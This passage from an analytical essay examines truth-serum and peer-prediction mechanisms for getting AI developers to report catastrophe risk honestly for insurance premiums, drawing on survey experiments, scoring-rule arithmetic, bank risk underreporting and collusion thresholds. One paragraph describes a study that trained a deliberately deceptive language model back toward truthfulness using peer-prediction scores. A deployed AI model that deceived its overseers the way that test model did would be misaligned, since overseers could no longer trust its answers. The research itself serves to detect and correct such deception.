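Cvitanić and colleagues suggest replacing the forecasts with another task when people who share an answer have very different information about the rest of the sample. Any task works if people with different answers would choose differently in it. AI developers, for example, might forecast serious incidents at their own company over the next six months. An engineer who knows that monitoring has failed should forecast more incidents than a confident colleague, and should then want to join others who expect trouble. But the agency would have to check the incidents independently and assume that people who fear a catastrophe also expect more of these smaller incidents.

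### Turning honest answers into a premium

Even an honest panel can be wrong. Prelec describes a survey that asked Americans whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but 67% said yes, and they were as confident as the 33% who said no. On average, respondents had predicted that only 23% would say no. The correct answer was therefore "surprisingly popular", meaning that more people gave it than respondents had predicted. People who knew the real capital also knew that many others would get it wrong, but those others didn't realize they were missing anything.

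The serum's scores also suggest a way to find the truth, because in the honest equilibrium a respondent's total score rises with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual distribution of answers. In the warning example, warned respondents total +0.55 and unwarned ones −0.55. The difference is ln 3, because the warned were certain of the real danger and the unwarned gave it a probability of 1/3. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, proved that, under certain conditions, only logarithmic payoffs like the serum's rank experts this way when the organiser doesn't know the prior. An agency that switched to a small-group version would generally lose this ranking. Prelec notes that giving more weight to high scorers can correct for careless respondents, but that too much weight overshoots the truth.

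The ranking may be of little use for AI catastrophe, because perhaps nobody knows the probability that an advanced AI model will cause a disaster, whereas somebody in the Philadelphia survey knew the answer. If "over 10%" proves surprisingly popular among experts, we learn that they are more worried than they realised, but not whether their worry is justified. If they all rely on the same mistaken theory, their honest answers will all be wrong.

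The agency also needs a rule for combining many reports into one probability. Suppose it asks about a $100 billion disaster and gets the alarmed distribution from the final-century example. Suppose it then treats "under 1%" as 0.1%, "1–10%" as 3% and "over 10%" as 20%.

| Rule | Probability | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0.1% | $100 million |
| Geometric mean | 1.4% | $1.4 billion |
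| Median | 3% | $3 billion |
| Mean | 6.9% | $6.9 billion |
| Surprisingly popular answer | 20% | $20 billion |

The same honest reports can therefore justify premiums that differ by a factor of 200, and Trout's proposal doesn't specify which rule to use. The mean is most defensible if the agency thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because it is then the agency's own probability. But it gives each respondent the most influence over the premium. On a panel of 20, one respondent who switched from "under 1%" to "over 10%" would add about $1 billion to the premium under the mean, and nothing under the median.

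## Experiments on the truth serum

The theorem behind the Bayesian truth serum assumes respondents who reason perfectly and care only about their scores. Researchers have also tested the serum on real people, mostly students and online workers, and in some experiments paid them to lie.

### Paying people to lie

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, gave people lists of names and terms and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items were made up, such as "Miriam Fischer", so anyone who claimed to recognise one was lying, careless or mistaken. Some participants earned extra money for every item they claimed to recognise.

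In the first experiment, 133 people at two universities responded to 72 items. The researchers told the serum groups that an MIT professor had invented a way of scoring surveys that rewards honesty, but did not explain the formula. In these groups, the third with the highest scores won $25 each, while in the other groups a randomly chosen third won $25 each. In the second experiment, 117 students answered questions online about 60 items. The serum groups earned $1.50 per point of information score and, after each item, saw how much each answer paid. The other groups earned a flat 25 cents per item.

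The table shows what share of the invented items people claimed to recognise.

| Experiment | Extra pay per item claimed | Neither serum nor extra pay | Extra pay only | Serum only | Serum and extra pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 cents | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second | 25 cents | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The serum cancelled almost all of the effect of paying people to lie. It barely changed how many real items people claimed, so they had not just become reluctant to claim anything. Another experiment paid 70 people 15 cents for each item they claimed. Those who signed an oath to tell the truth claimed 52% of the invented items, and those under the serum claimed 21%.

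One result is less encouraging for a survey of AI developers. Weaver and Prelec calculated the scores the formula would have given the first experiment's "extra pay only" group, whose members had not been told about honesty scores. Claiming to recognise a made-up item would have scored +0.23 on average, and denying it +0.08. The formula would have rewarded the lie because more people exaggerated than the group had forecast. Developers all have the same reason to understate their risk, and if enough of a panel did so, an honest developer could lose money. Trout's plan to have independent experts make up most of the panel would reduce this danger.

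People also exaggerate when they promise money to good causes. Weaver and Prelec asked 114 people to vote on whether everyone in their group should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favour. When it was hypothetical, 76% were in favour, but the serum reduced this to 47%. The four groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the true difference between the serum vote and the binding vote could have been 20 percentage points.

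Barrage and Lee (2010), in *A penny for your thoughts*, got a weaker result from a similar experiment with students. Across their two votes, Lehmann calculates average support of 40% for a binding donation, 81% for a hypothetical one, and 66% for a hypothetical one under the serum. The serum therefore closed just over a third of the gap, and warning people about the bias worked equally well. The serum affected only women and inexperienced participants, so Lehmann suggests it may not work well on panels of experienced men.

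The largest tests used coins and dice. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked 3,854 American online workers to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for every head they reported. Under the serum, the third of workers with the highest scores also won 50 cents. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. The workers reported 43% tails without the serum and 47% with it, which implies that they misreported about 14% of their tails as heads without the serum and 6% with it. In a test with dice, which paid 3,007 workers a cent per spot reported, the serum also reduced lying but did not end it.

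### The formula or the promise

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told people that honest answers would be rewarded but didn't reveal the scoring formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and points out that it would work just as well if the researchers never calculated a score. The experiments may therefore show only that people trust a promise from scientists. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that "the threat of an angry god" might have worked as well.

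The coin test supports this objection especially strongly. Everybody knows that a fair coin comes up tails half the time, so honesty and lying both score zero if everyone else is honest, as with a question that a poll has already answered. The workers also did not see their scores. The promise, or the suspicion that somebody was checking, must have caused the improvement.

The promise that honest answers have the highest expected reward can also be false, because no organiser can guarantee in advance that the theorem's assumptions hold. Lehmann cites a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues in which honesty did not maximise expected reward.

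A few experiments come closer to testing the formula itself. In their third experiment, Weaver and Prelec told 27 people only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. They didn't ask for honesty or say that honest answers would earn more. After each of the 60 items, participants saw their earnings. Overall they claimed 19% of the inventions, compared with 24% for the second experiment's control group and 13% for its serum group. But they improved over time, and over the last 15 items they claimed fewer inventions than either of those groups, although only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

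This shows that people can learn from their scores alone that false claims lose money. But nobody was paying these 27 people to lie, and their scores came from the earlier serum group, whose members had heard the promise. They were learning a fixed set of payments, whereas developers' payments would depend on one another's answers. A developer that answered a few questions a year would also have far fewer chances to learn than someone who answered 60 in one sitting.

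Frank and colleagues tested the promise with and without visible scores. In the dice test, showing workers the current score for each answer did not significantly improve their reports of individual rolls. In another test, workers chose their own pay for a quiz, from 10 cents to $1. Fewer of them asked for the full dollar when they could see the scores, but nobody knows which choices were honest.

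The best evidence that a payment formula can work without telling people that honesty is best comes from peer betting, a simpler scheme in which people bet on how others will answer. Lehmann describes a 2025 study by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee in which participants received a full explanation of the payments and no hint that honesty was best. They had to work out which of two boxes was the right one, and could do unpaid tasks to get more evidence. Those who bet on each other's answers did more of these tasks than people on fixed pay, but fewer than people who bet on the real outcome. In a second study, peer betting increased admissions of breaking infection-control guidance by 10%, but participants said they understood the survey less well. A closely related scheme had no effect in a separate study.

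Explaining the payments can also make people less honest. In a simple peer prediction game, Gao and colleagues showed players the possible payments, and the players soon coordinated on false reports. *Belief Elicitation* examines a scoring rule that pays in chances of winning a prize, under which honesty is the best strategy whatever others do. When participants had clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of their reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Weaver and Prelec thought that explaining the serum's formula might do more harm than good, by confusing people or encouraging them to game it.

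### Trials that found little or no effect

The serum has done less well in ordinary surveys, where nobody pays people to lie. In *Incentives in Surveys*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2019) asked 864 Americans about their feelings, their preferences between states of health, and their knowledge of language terms. Participants earned $2.58 on average, but under the serum the amount ranged from $1.29 to $3.87 depending on their score. The serum made no difference to the answers. When the researchers filled in a default answer, the serum made people more likely to change it in the questions about feelings but not in those about health.

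Four of the language terms were made up, and the serum did not make participants less likely to claim they knew them. Baillon and colleagues considered this consistent with Weaver and Prelec's 2013 results, but Weaver and Prelec had found a clear reduction even without extra pay, from 24% to 13% in their second experiment. The results may differ because Baillon's participants knew that some terms were made up and Weaver and Prelec's did not.

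*Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (Schoenegger and Verheyen, 2022) failed to replicate Schoenegger's earlier finding that the serum changed people's answers to four of seven questions on topics such as torture and free will. The new study was a registered report, which means a journal reviewed and accepted its plan before the researchers collected any data. Schoenegger and Verheyen asked 706 people in Britain the same questions, with a £1 bonus for the top-scoring third, and found no significant difference on any of them. On one question, the p-value was six millionths above the significance threshold of 0.007, and the study could have missed small effects.

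A second registered report, *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025), was more damaging. It asked 877 people whether they agreed with statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". The researchers predicted that the serum would make people more willing to admit unpopular views, but those in the serum condition agreed slightly less. The serum may have backfired, or the researchers may have misjudged which answers people found embarrassing.

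In the most recent trial, reported in *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2026) asked 498 Dutch students and 1,298 American adults to make choices about health and length of life. The serum again made no difference. The researchers note that it is hard to explain to respondents why honesty is in their interest.

These results do not refute the experiments that paid people to lie. Neither registered report offered money for a false answer, so participants may already have been answering honestly, in which case the serum could not have made them more honest. The tests with money at stake are closer to a developer's situation, but they are older and mostly small, and they relied heavily on the promise.

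After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann concluded that nobody can yet recommend using them in science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. The main reason is that the mechanisms are complex, and payments can't influence people who don't understand how their answers affect their pay. This conclusion is fair for the formulas, but Lehmann also concluded that promising a reward for honesty robustly improves accuracy, which seems too generous given the two registered reports.

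Lehmann wants researchers to develop simpler schemes, but these have their own problems. Zawojska and Krawczyk tried choice-matching in Warsaw, where they asked residents how much they would pay for new solar panels and how much of a budget they would spend on reforestation. The method works only if people expect those who value solar panels more to spend more on trees. Only 54% of respondents expected this, and 25% expected the opposite.

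### Would a company respond in the same way?

Students have little reason to question a promise that honest answers earn more, but a developer would give the rules to its lawyers and game theorists, who would find that the promise depends on other people's honesty and leaves out the premium. An agency that used the formula to set fees would probably have to publish it, and might face a legal challenge if it misled companies about their own interests. The promise may have produced most of the effect in the experiments, but it would have little influence on developers.

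On the other hand, a company that calculates carefully is closer than a student to the theorem's ideal respondent, and would be more likely to notice if honesty earned the highest score. The experiments could therefore underestimate the serum's effect on a company where the theorem's assumptions hold, and overestimate it where they don't.

The experiments also benefited from people's ordinary honesty. In the first recognition experiment, people paid 10 cents per item with no serum to deter them could have claimed all 72 items, but they claimed only 43 on average, giving up $2.89 each. Managers who answer to shareholders might be less willing to give up hundreds of millions of dollars. There is a little evidence about professionals with something to hide. Baillon and colleagues cite a 2012 study by John, Loewenstein and Prelec in which the serum led more psychologists to admit to questionable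 research practices, though admitting to them did not raise anyone's insurance premium.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted Schoenebeck and Yu's scheme to language models, so that a model's answer scores well if it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. Training a deceptive 8-billion-parameter model to prefer high-scoring answers restored most of the truthfulness it had lost in earlier training, even when a model about one-sixtieth of its size calculated the scores. Training pushes a model towards higher scores whether or not it understands or trusts the formula, so the experiment tests the formula itself. It is weak evidence of how companies would respond, because the model's only reward was the score, whereas a developer also gains from a lower premium.

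The stakes in these experiments were much smaller than those a developer would face. Participants in the recognition experiments could collect at most $15 for claiming every item, while the developer in the earlier example stood to save $900 million, or 60 million times as much, by reporting a 0.1% risk instead of 1%. In all the tests that paid people to lie, the researchers also promised a larger reward for honesty, so the tests don't show what people do when lying pays more. In the first recognition experiment, for example, claiming every item would have earned a typical participant in the group with both the serum and extra pay another $4.17, while Weaver and Prelec valued honesty at $8.33, a one-in-three chance of winning $25.

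## What a firm saves by underreporting and what honesty would have to pay

When AI developers' reports help set their own premiums, an agency would have to offer them enormous sums to make honesty more profitable than lying, as it was in those experiments.

### The trade-off under a proper scoring rule

Suppose a developer believes its risk is p, reports r and pays a premium of rL, where L is the size of the loss. The agency also pays it K dollars per unit of score. Under the quadratic rule, leaving out a constant, the developer expects

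−K(r − p)² − rL

As the report falls, the premium falls at a steady rate, but the score falls faster and faster. The developer does best at

r = p − L/2K

or at zero if this is negative. Under the logarithmic rule, it does best where K(p − r) = Lr(1 − r). For small risks, this is roughly

r = pK/(K + L)

The table applies both formulas to a developer with a 1% risk of causing a $100 billion loss.

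| Scale K | Report under the quadratic rule | Report under the logarithmic rule | Logarithmic penalty after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0 | 0.01% | $9 billion |
| $100 billion | 0 | 0.5% | $530 billion |
| $900 billion | 0 | 0.9% | $4.2 trillion |
| $5 trillion | 0 | 0.98% | $23 trillion |
| $50 trillion | 0.9% | 0.998% | $230 trillion |

The agency needs a scale of about $900 billion under the logarithmic rule, or $50 trillion under the quadratic rule, to limit the understatement to a tenth. The logarithmic rule is cheaper because it penalises small errors in small probabilities more heavily.

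Neither scale is practical. At a scale of $900 billion, the logarithmic penalty would be about $8 billion in a year without a catastrophe, nine times the premium. After a catastrophe it would be $4.2 trillion, more than 200 times the value of a $20 billion developer, so nobody could collect it.

### The price of honesty under the truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum avoids that problem because it pays out before any catastrophe. But the payment a developer loses by lying still has to exceed what it saves. In the coin-toss example, a respondent who hides a warning loses about 0.80 units of score. If reporting the warning would raise the developer's premium by $500 million, the agency has to pay more than about $620 million per unit of score ($500 million ÷ 0.80).

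The required scale grows as the evidence gets weaker or the danger gets rarer. The table uses the earlier examples, plus one in which the evidence is so weak that a firm loses only 0.05 units by lying. The rare danger is the one that affects 1% of models.

| Method | Example | Units lost by hiding a warning | Scale needed to outweigh $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | Coin tosses | 0.80 | $620 million |
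| Truth serum | Rare danger | 0.18 | $2.8 billion |
| Truth serum | Weak evidence | 0.05 | $10 billion |
| Witkowski and Parkes' version | Rare danger | 0.024 | $21 billion |
| 2005 peer prediction | Rare danger | 0.005 | $100 billion |

For the rare danger, underreporting would save a developer much more than $500 million. The fair premium was about $7.5 billion for a developer that saw the warning sign and $220 million for one that didn't. To outweigh that difference of about $7.3 billion, the truth serum would have to pay about $40 billion per unit.

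In *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, Jurca and Faltings apply the same condition to online reviews. Self-interested people tell the truth only if the reward covers the effort of reporting and whatever they could gain by lying. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) lets the designer choose how much more honesty must pay than lying, then calculates the lowest payments that achieve that margin. This can reduce the cost, but the margin still depends on the premium.

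### Who pays for it

In principle, the serum's payments come from the other respondents. At $620 million per unit, if the danger in the coin example is real, each respondent who saw a warning collects about $340 million and each one who didn't owes the same amount. Most respondents in Trout's scheme would be independent experts, who couldn't pay $340 million. The agency could use the large scale only for developers and a small one for the experts, since each respondent's incentive depends only on their own scale. But the payments would then no longer balance, and if five developers had all seen warnings, the agency would owe them about $1.7 billion, whereas Trout wanted to spend the fee revenue on safety research.

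A developer may not be able to pay what it owes. If the panel expected 10% of respondents to give an answer and only 1% do, that answer's information score is −2.3. At $10 billion per unit, a developer worth $20 billion would lose $23 billion on that answer.

The reward for honesty can also cancel the extra premium that a riskier developer is supposed to pay. In the coin example, the developer with a warning pays an extra $500 million in premium but collects $340 million for its honesty, for a net cost of about $160 million. A developer without a warning expects to lose about $115 million on its score. The riskier developer therefore expects to pay only about $45 million more than the safer one, instead of $500 million. If the agency raises the scale by another 10% as a safety margin, the difference disappears.

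The problem is worse if the agency can't fine developers at all, because a liar then receives at least zero. An honest developer must therefore receive at least the $500 million it could have saved by lying, so the cheapest scheme that makes honesty worthwhile refunds the whole surcharge.

Deposit insurance, in which a government guarantees bank deposits and charges banks for the guarantee, faces a similar obstacle. In *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?*, Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor studied banks that know their own risks better than the insurer does. They proved that in a competitive, deregulated market, premiums can't both reflect risk and give banks a reason to be honest unless the government subsidises the banks. The one exception is when the insurer is the least risk-averse party in the economy. A government might claim to meet that condition for ordinary bank failures, but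 probably not for a loss of several trillion dollars.

This result leaves out comparisons between developers' reports, which let the agency add a charge that depends only on what other developers report. A developer that has seen a warning expects others to have seen one too, so it expects to pay more, and it can't lower the charge by lying.

### Leaving out a firm's own report

Trout suggests a leave-one-out fee as an alternative to "dramatically scaling" the serum's payments. The agency would calculate each developer's fee from the other developers' reports. Understating the risk would then save a developer nothing, and if it had no other stake in the answer, even a small reward would make honesty the better choice.

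But the agency can no longer use the developer's own knowledge to set its price. The two developers above have fair premiums of $7.5 billion and $220 million. If nobody else has evidence about their models, the rest of the panel puts both risks at the prior of 1%, and both developers pay $1 billion, as they would have without a survey.

The fee works much better for dangers that developers share. Suppose either every developer's model has the danger or none does, and three of a developer's four rivals report the warning sign. Their reports alone raise the estimate from 1% to about 53%, so the developer pays a high fee whatever it reports. The scheme can therefore price a flaw in a training method that the whole industry uses, but it can't price a problem that only one company has, such as a broken monitor.

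An agency might hope to compromise by giving the developer's report a small weight, w, in its own fee. The gain from lying then shrinks in proportion, and the best report under the quadratic rule becomes

r = p − wL/2K

If the fee uses the mean of 20 reports, w is 1/20, and the logarithmic rule needs a scale of about $45 billion instead of $900 billion. But the developer's private knowledge then has only a twentieth of its former effect on the fee. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* describes a similar compromise for banks that use their own risk models. In its model, a supervisor who has to pay for audits makes capital requirements less sensitive to reported risk than would otherwise be ideal, because banks then have less to gain from a biased risk model.

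The leave-one-out fee also weakens the incentive to make models safer, which was the reason for charging a premium. The earlier $300 million safety measure saved the developer $500 million in premium by halving a 1% risk. Under a leave-one-out fee, the measure pays for itself only if other people lower their estimates by at least 60% of the actual reduction in risk. A developer would therefore prefer safety work that outsiders can see, such as a published test, to fixing a flaw that only its own engineers know about.

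This could be useful if it led companies to give evaluators more access. But it would also give them a new reason to hide bad news. A developer with a broken monitor could safely tell the agency, but telling the independent experts would raise their estimates and, with them, the developer's fee. Companies would gain most by publishing good results and keeping bad ones confidential.

The wording of the questions could make the fee even less informative. Trout's sample question is about the likelihood of a disaster from any AI trained with a given amount of computing power, not from a particular company's model. A developer that based its answer on alarming results from its own tests would raise its competitors' fees but not its own. Trout expects the fees to show developers which risks they have to reduce, but under this wording a company that reduced its own risk would mostly lower other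 companies' fees.

### Compensating a forecaster for its stake

Another approach is to leave the stake in place and pay the forecaster to ignore it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall. The mayor asks for the chance of rain from a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor books the hall.

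Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster an ordinary proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. If the booking is worth $500 to the forecaster, the mayor deducts $500 whenever the forecast leads to a booking. The deduction cancels the benefit, leaving only the score. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. The mayor doesn't have to reveal the decision rule in advance, as long as the forecaster can check afterwards which decision the mayor made.

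Cancelling the stake works well when the stake is a side effect of the decision, but when it is the premium itself, cancelling it means refunding the premium. If the score depends on whether a catastrophe occurs, only one design charges an honest developer its fair premium on average without rewarding misreports. For any given report, the developer's expected payment is a straight-line function of its true risk, p. It must equal the fair premium, pL, at the reported risk, and it can't fall below pL anywhere, or developers with other risks would gain by giving the same report. Since pL is also a straight line, the two lines must be identical. The developer therefore pays nothing if there is no catastrophe and L if there is one, which is the ordinary liability that the premium was supposed to replace because developers couldn't pay it.

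Scoring a developer against its peers avoids this trap unless the developer's secret is unrelated to both the peers' reports and any outcome the agency will see. In that case, no payment formula can give a developer that has the secret a reason to answer differently from one that doesn't.

Boutilier's method also requires the agency to know what the stake is worth. If the agency knows each possible benefit only to within a range of width δ, a forecaster can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or at most δ if the agency always picks the same point in the range, such as the bottom. If the agency knew only that avoiding a bad report was worth between $200 million and $700 million, those limits would be $1 billion and $500 million.

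Forecasters must also be willing to take part. Someone who expects the decision to go their way without a forecast would rather stay silent than accept a deduction. To get every forecaster to take part, the agency may have to offer up to the full difference between the forecaster's best and worst outcomes. Boutilier notes that willingness matters less if the decision-maker can compel forecasts, as Trout's scheme would do for developers. Boutilier's simplest advice is to ask people with little stake in the decision, which favours independent experts over developers.

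### Stakes outside the scheme

Under a leave-one-out fee, a developer's report doesn't affect its own premium, but other people may still act on the report. Lehmann notes that people behave very differently when they care what the organiser does with their answers, as political advisers usually do, and that the organiser then needs different methods.

Lawsuits give developers one reason to underreport. If a company told the government that its model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster and then released it, victims' lawyers would want to use that report in court. A law could bar them from using it, but companies would have to trust that it would still protect them after a disaster.

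Investors' reactions matter at least as much. If news of a high estimate cut the value of a $20 billion developer by 5%, its owners would lose $1 billion, as much as the fair premium for a 1% risk of a $100 billion loss. The agency could keep individual reports secret, but it would still have to worry about leaks, particularly if a company was about to sell shares.

Regulators often act at a threshold, which creates a different kind of stake. Suppose they block any model with a reported risk above 2%, and release is worth $500 million to the developer. If the agency pays a quadratic score at $1 million per unit, the developer will always report 2% or less, because the largest possible penalty is $1 million. Even at $50 trillion per unit, a developer that believes the risk is 2.3% does better to report 2%. Boutilier argues that misreports this close to a threshold do little harm, since the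 decision-maker is nearly indifferent there. That argument is reasonable for a release decision, but less so for a premium, where a difference of 0.3 percentage points is worth $300 million.

The agency could deduct an estimate of each of these stakes, as in Boutilier's method. But the value of avoiding a lawsuit or reassuring investors also depends on private information, and a company asked to state that value would have the usual reasons to distort it.

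### Banks that help set their own capital requirements

No government has priced AI risk from developers' reports, but bank regulators have run a similar system for years. They require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses fall on the owners first. The riskier a bank's assets, the more capital it must hold. Large banks can measure much of that risk with their own models, so they can lower their capital requirement by reporting less risk.

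*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared 16 large banks' reported trading risk with their later losses. Each bank reported its value-at-risk, the daily loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter. Across 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013, losses exceeded this figure an average of 0.54 times a quarter, close to the rate expected from honest reporting. However, the average rose from 0.09 before 2007 to 1.52 during the financial crisis.

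Within a given bank, when capital fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more of these excess losses in the next quarter, an increase equal to about twice the usual number. A riskier portfolio can't explain this, because an honest bank with a riskier portfolio would have reported a larger value-at-risk. Bad models could explain it if they failed just when capital was low, so Begley and colleagues also looked at the penalty. A bank with more than four excess losses in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. Banks just over that limit, which had already incurred much of the penalty, had almost five times as many excess losses in the following quarter as banks just under it.

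*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) has the cleanest comparison. When Germany introduced new capital rules in 2007, large banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. Two banks could therefore estimate the same company's chance of default in the same year while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than the others.

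The banks apparently knew that the loans they had rated as safer were riskier than those ratings implied, because they charged similar or higher interest on them. Losses on those loans were also similar or higher. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied 15 banks that had shared in the same large loans in the United States. On average, one bank's default estimates were 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks. The difference between low-capital and high-capital banks' estimates reached one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value, on which its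 capital requirement depends, by about a third. This evidence shows that banks disagreed in a self-serving way, but not which of them was right. However, the pattern was strongest for private companies, about which outsiders know least, and low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans.

Most of these banks could have underreported risk without lying outright. Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimate for an existing loan when it moved to the new system. The worst errors were in loans made after the reform. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that reported risk varied with technical choices such as the simulation method and the amount of historical data, and that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods. AI developers would have even more freedom of this kind. METR's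 estimate of the research speed-up at Anthropic varied widely with the method of analysis, and a company could defend almost any figure in such a range without misstating a fact.

How far the comparison applies to AI depends on what kept the banks' understatement to around a quarter. Supervisors had to approve their models, and trading losses and loan defaults soon exposed bad estimates. An AI developer reporting the chance of a catastrophe has no similar record of outcomes to test its estimate. It would also pay its premium outright, whereas banks only have to hold their capital. Both differences suggest that developers would understate their risk by more than banks did. On the other hand, none of these banks received a reward for honesty. The logarithmic rule would need a scale of about $300 billion to limit a developer's understatement to a quarter.

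The banks also had no way to lower their capital requirements by influencing one another's estimates. Plosser and Santos wanted regulators to give banks a reason to report without bias, but warned against relying on formal comparisons between banks. A bank that expects such a comparison may report what it thinks other banks believe instead of its own estimate.

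## Collusion among a few firms

When an agency scores developers by comparing their answers, a false answer can pay better than the truth if enough of them give it. In an uninformative equilibrium, each developer reports "no warning" because it expects the others to, and a lone honest report would lose money. In explicit collusion, developers agree to give the same false answer. In tacit coordination, developers that answer the same survey every year learn from their scores and fees what the others are doing, and settle on a false answer without discussing it. A government can fine companies for explicit collusion, but it will struggle to fine them when they have made no agreement.

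### How many firms it takes

In the worked example of peer prediction, each respondent has a two-in-three chance of seeing a warning sign. Before seeing any evidence, an honest respondent with honest peers expects to score 2/3 × 0.68 + 1/3 × 0.52, or about 0.63. If everyone reports "no warning" whatever they have seen, each scores 0.68, and if everyone reports "warning", each scores 0.92. Both patterns are equilibria. For example, when all its peers report "no warning", a developer that reports its warning scores −0.28 instead of 0.68.

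Call a respondent silent if it always reports "no warning", and let f be the share of its peers who are silent too. It scores 0.68 against a silent peer. Honest peers report a warning two-thirds of the time, so against them it averages 2/3 × 0.28 + 1/3 × 0.68, or about 0.413. Silence therefore pays more than universal honesty when

0.68f + 0.413(1 − f) > 0.627

which requires f to be above about 80%. If silence also saves an average of 0.1 score units in premiums, the right-hand side falls to 0.527 and the threshold to about 42%. An average of 0.1 means 0.15 each time a developer hides a warning, because it has one to hide only two-thirds of the time. If each hidden warning saves 0.1, the threshold is 55%. None of these savings would tempt a developer to lie alone, since hiding a warning from honest peers costs 0.32.

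The table shows how many respondents would have to be silent for silence to pay.

| Average premium saving | Panel of five firms | Panel of five firms and 95 experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 81 |
| 0.1 units | 3 | 44 |

The experts pay no premium, so in the larger panel the five firms would have to persuade or bribe 39 people who gain nothing from a lower premium.

Silence can also spread without further agreement. A warned respondent does best to stay silent once it thinks the chance that a peer will report a warning is below 60%, which happens when more than a quarter of its peers are silent. If hiding a warning saves it 0.15 units, the threshold falls to a little over 13% of peers. With that saving, one rival known to be silent would make silence the best choice for the other four firms in the five-firm panel. In the panel of 100, it would take 14 silent peers, more than the five developers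 can supply.

Han and Tao derived the general threshold, which is the share of a respondent's peers who must join. It equals the expected loss from lying to honest peers, divided by how much more the agreed answer scores when a peer matches it than when a peer doesn't. For "no warning", this is 0.32/(0.68 − 0.28), or 80%. For "warning", it is 0.32/(0.92 + 0.28), or about 27%. A group below both thresholds can't gain by any joint strategy, even one in which its members behave differently. If an answer scores no more when a peer matches it than when a peer doesn't, even a unanimous group can't gain by agreeing on it. The logarithmic rule would raise the two thresholds only slightly, to about 83% and 28%.

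Developers would therefore score higher by raising a false alarm together than by staying silent together. They would prefer silence only if reporting a warning cost them more than 0.24 units in premiums, the difference between the two scores (0.92 and 0.68). That seems likely when premiums run to billions of dollars.

The thresholds are higher if members join a group only when they expect to gain no matter what evidence they later see. A false alarm then needs 44% of peers. A member who has seen a warning would score 0.68 either way, so silence never strictly benefits that member unless it also saves a premium. But Han and Tao assume that members agree on a strategy before seeing their evidence and don't share it afterwards. They were considering online workers with perhaps 30 seconds to answer, whereas developers would have weeks to compare test results. Han and Tao show that even a small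 group that shares its evidence can find a profitable deviation.

### Making honesty pay more than false agreement

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved that an agency can't design scores that always make honesty the best strategy if it doesn't know how common each kind of evidence is. Imagine one industry where two-thirds of developers see warnings and another where one-third do. If every developer in the first industry reports the opposite of what it saw, the agency receives the same pattern of reports as it would from honest developers in the second, so it must give the same scores. The same is true if the second industry's developers reverse their reports. Reversing therefore scores higher than honesty in whichever industry honesty scores lower, and equals it if honesty scores the same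 in both.

Swapping answers is a lesser danger for Trout's scheme, because a developer with clean test results would have to report a warning and pay a higher fee. Kong and Schoenebeck consider equilibria with swapped answers unnatural and risky. They also designed a scheme for four or more respondents that pays individuals for agreement but pays the group as a whole for disagreement. People who collude agree too much, which lowers everyone's payment. Honesty earns as much as swapping and more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy. Equilibria in which people follow different strategies might pay more than honesty. The possible gain shrinks as the group grows, but it may not be negligible with only five firms.

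If the agency does know how common each kind of evidence is, it can generally adjust the 2005 method for yes-or-no evidence so that honesty pays strictly more than every other equilibrium, as Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) showed in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*. As an illustration, suppose the agency deducts one unit from anyone whose peers all give the same answer. The deduction doesn't depend on the respondent's own report, so it leaves the incentive for honesty unchanged, but it lowers the payoff for unanimous silence from 0.68 to −0.32. However, honest developers would also lose one unit whenever they had all found a real danger.

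Another solution is to ask many similar questions. The agency can reward two respondents for agreeing on the same question, then subtract how often one's answer to a question matches the other's answer to a different one. With independent questions like the one in the example, honest respondents agree 73% of the time on the same question and 56% of the time on different ones, for a net score of about 0.18. Two respondents who always say "no warning" agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they score zero. Kong and colleagues note that in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme for many questions, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, although one dishonest equilibrium pays the same. But the agency would again have too few similar questions. According to Han and Tao, no known single-question scheme offers the strongest guarantees available with many questions.

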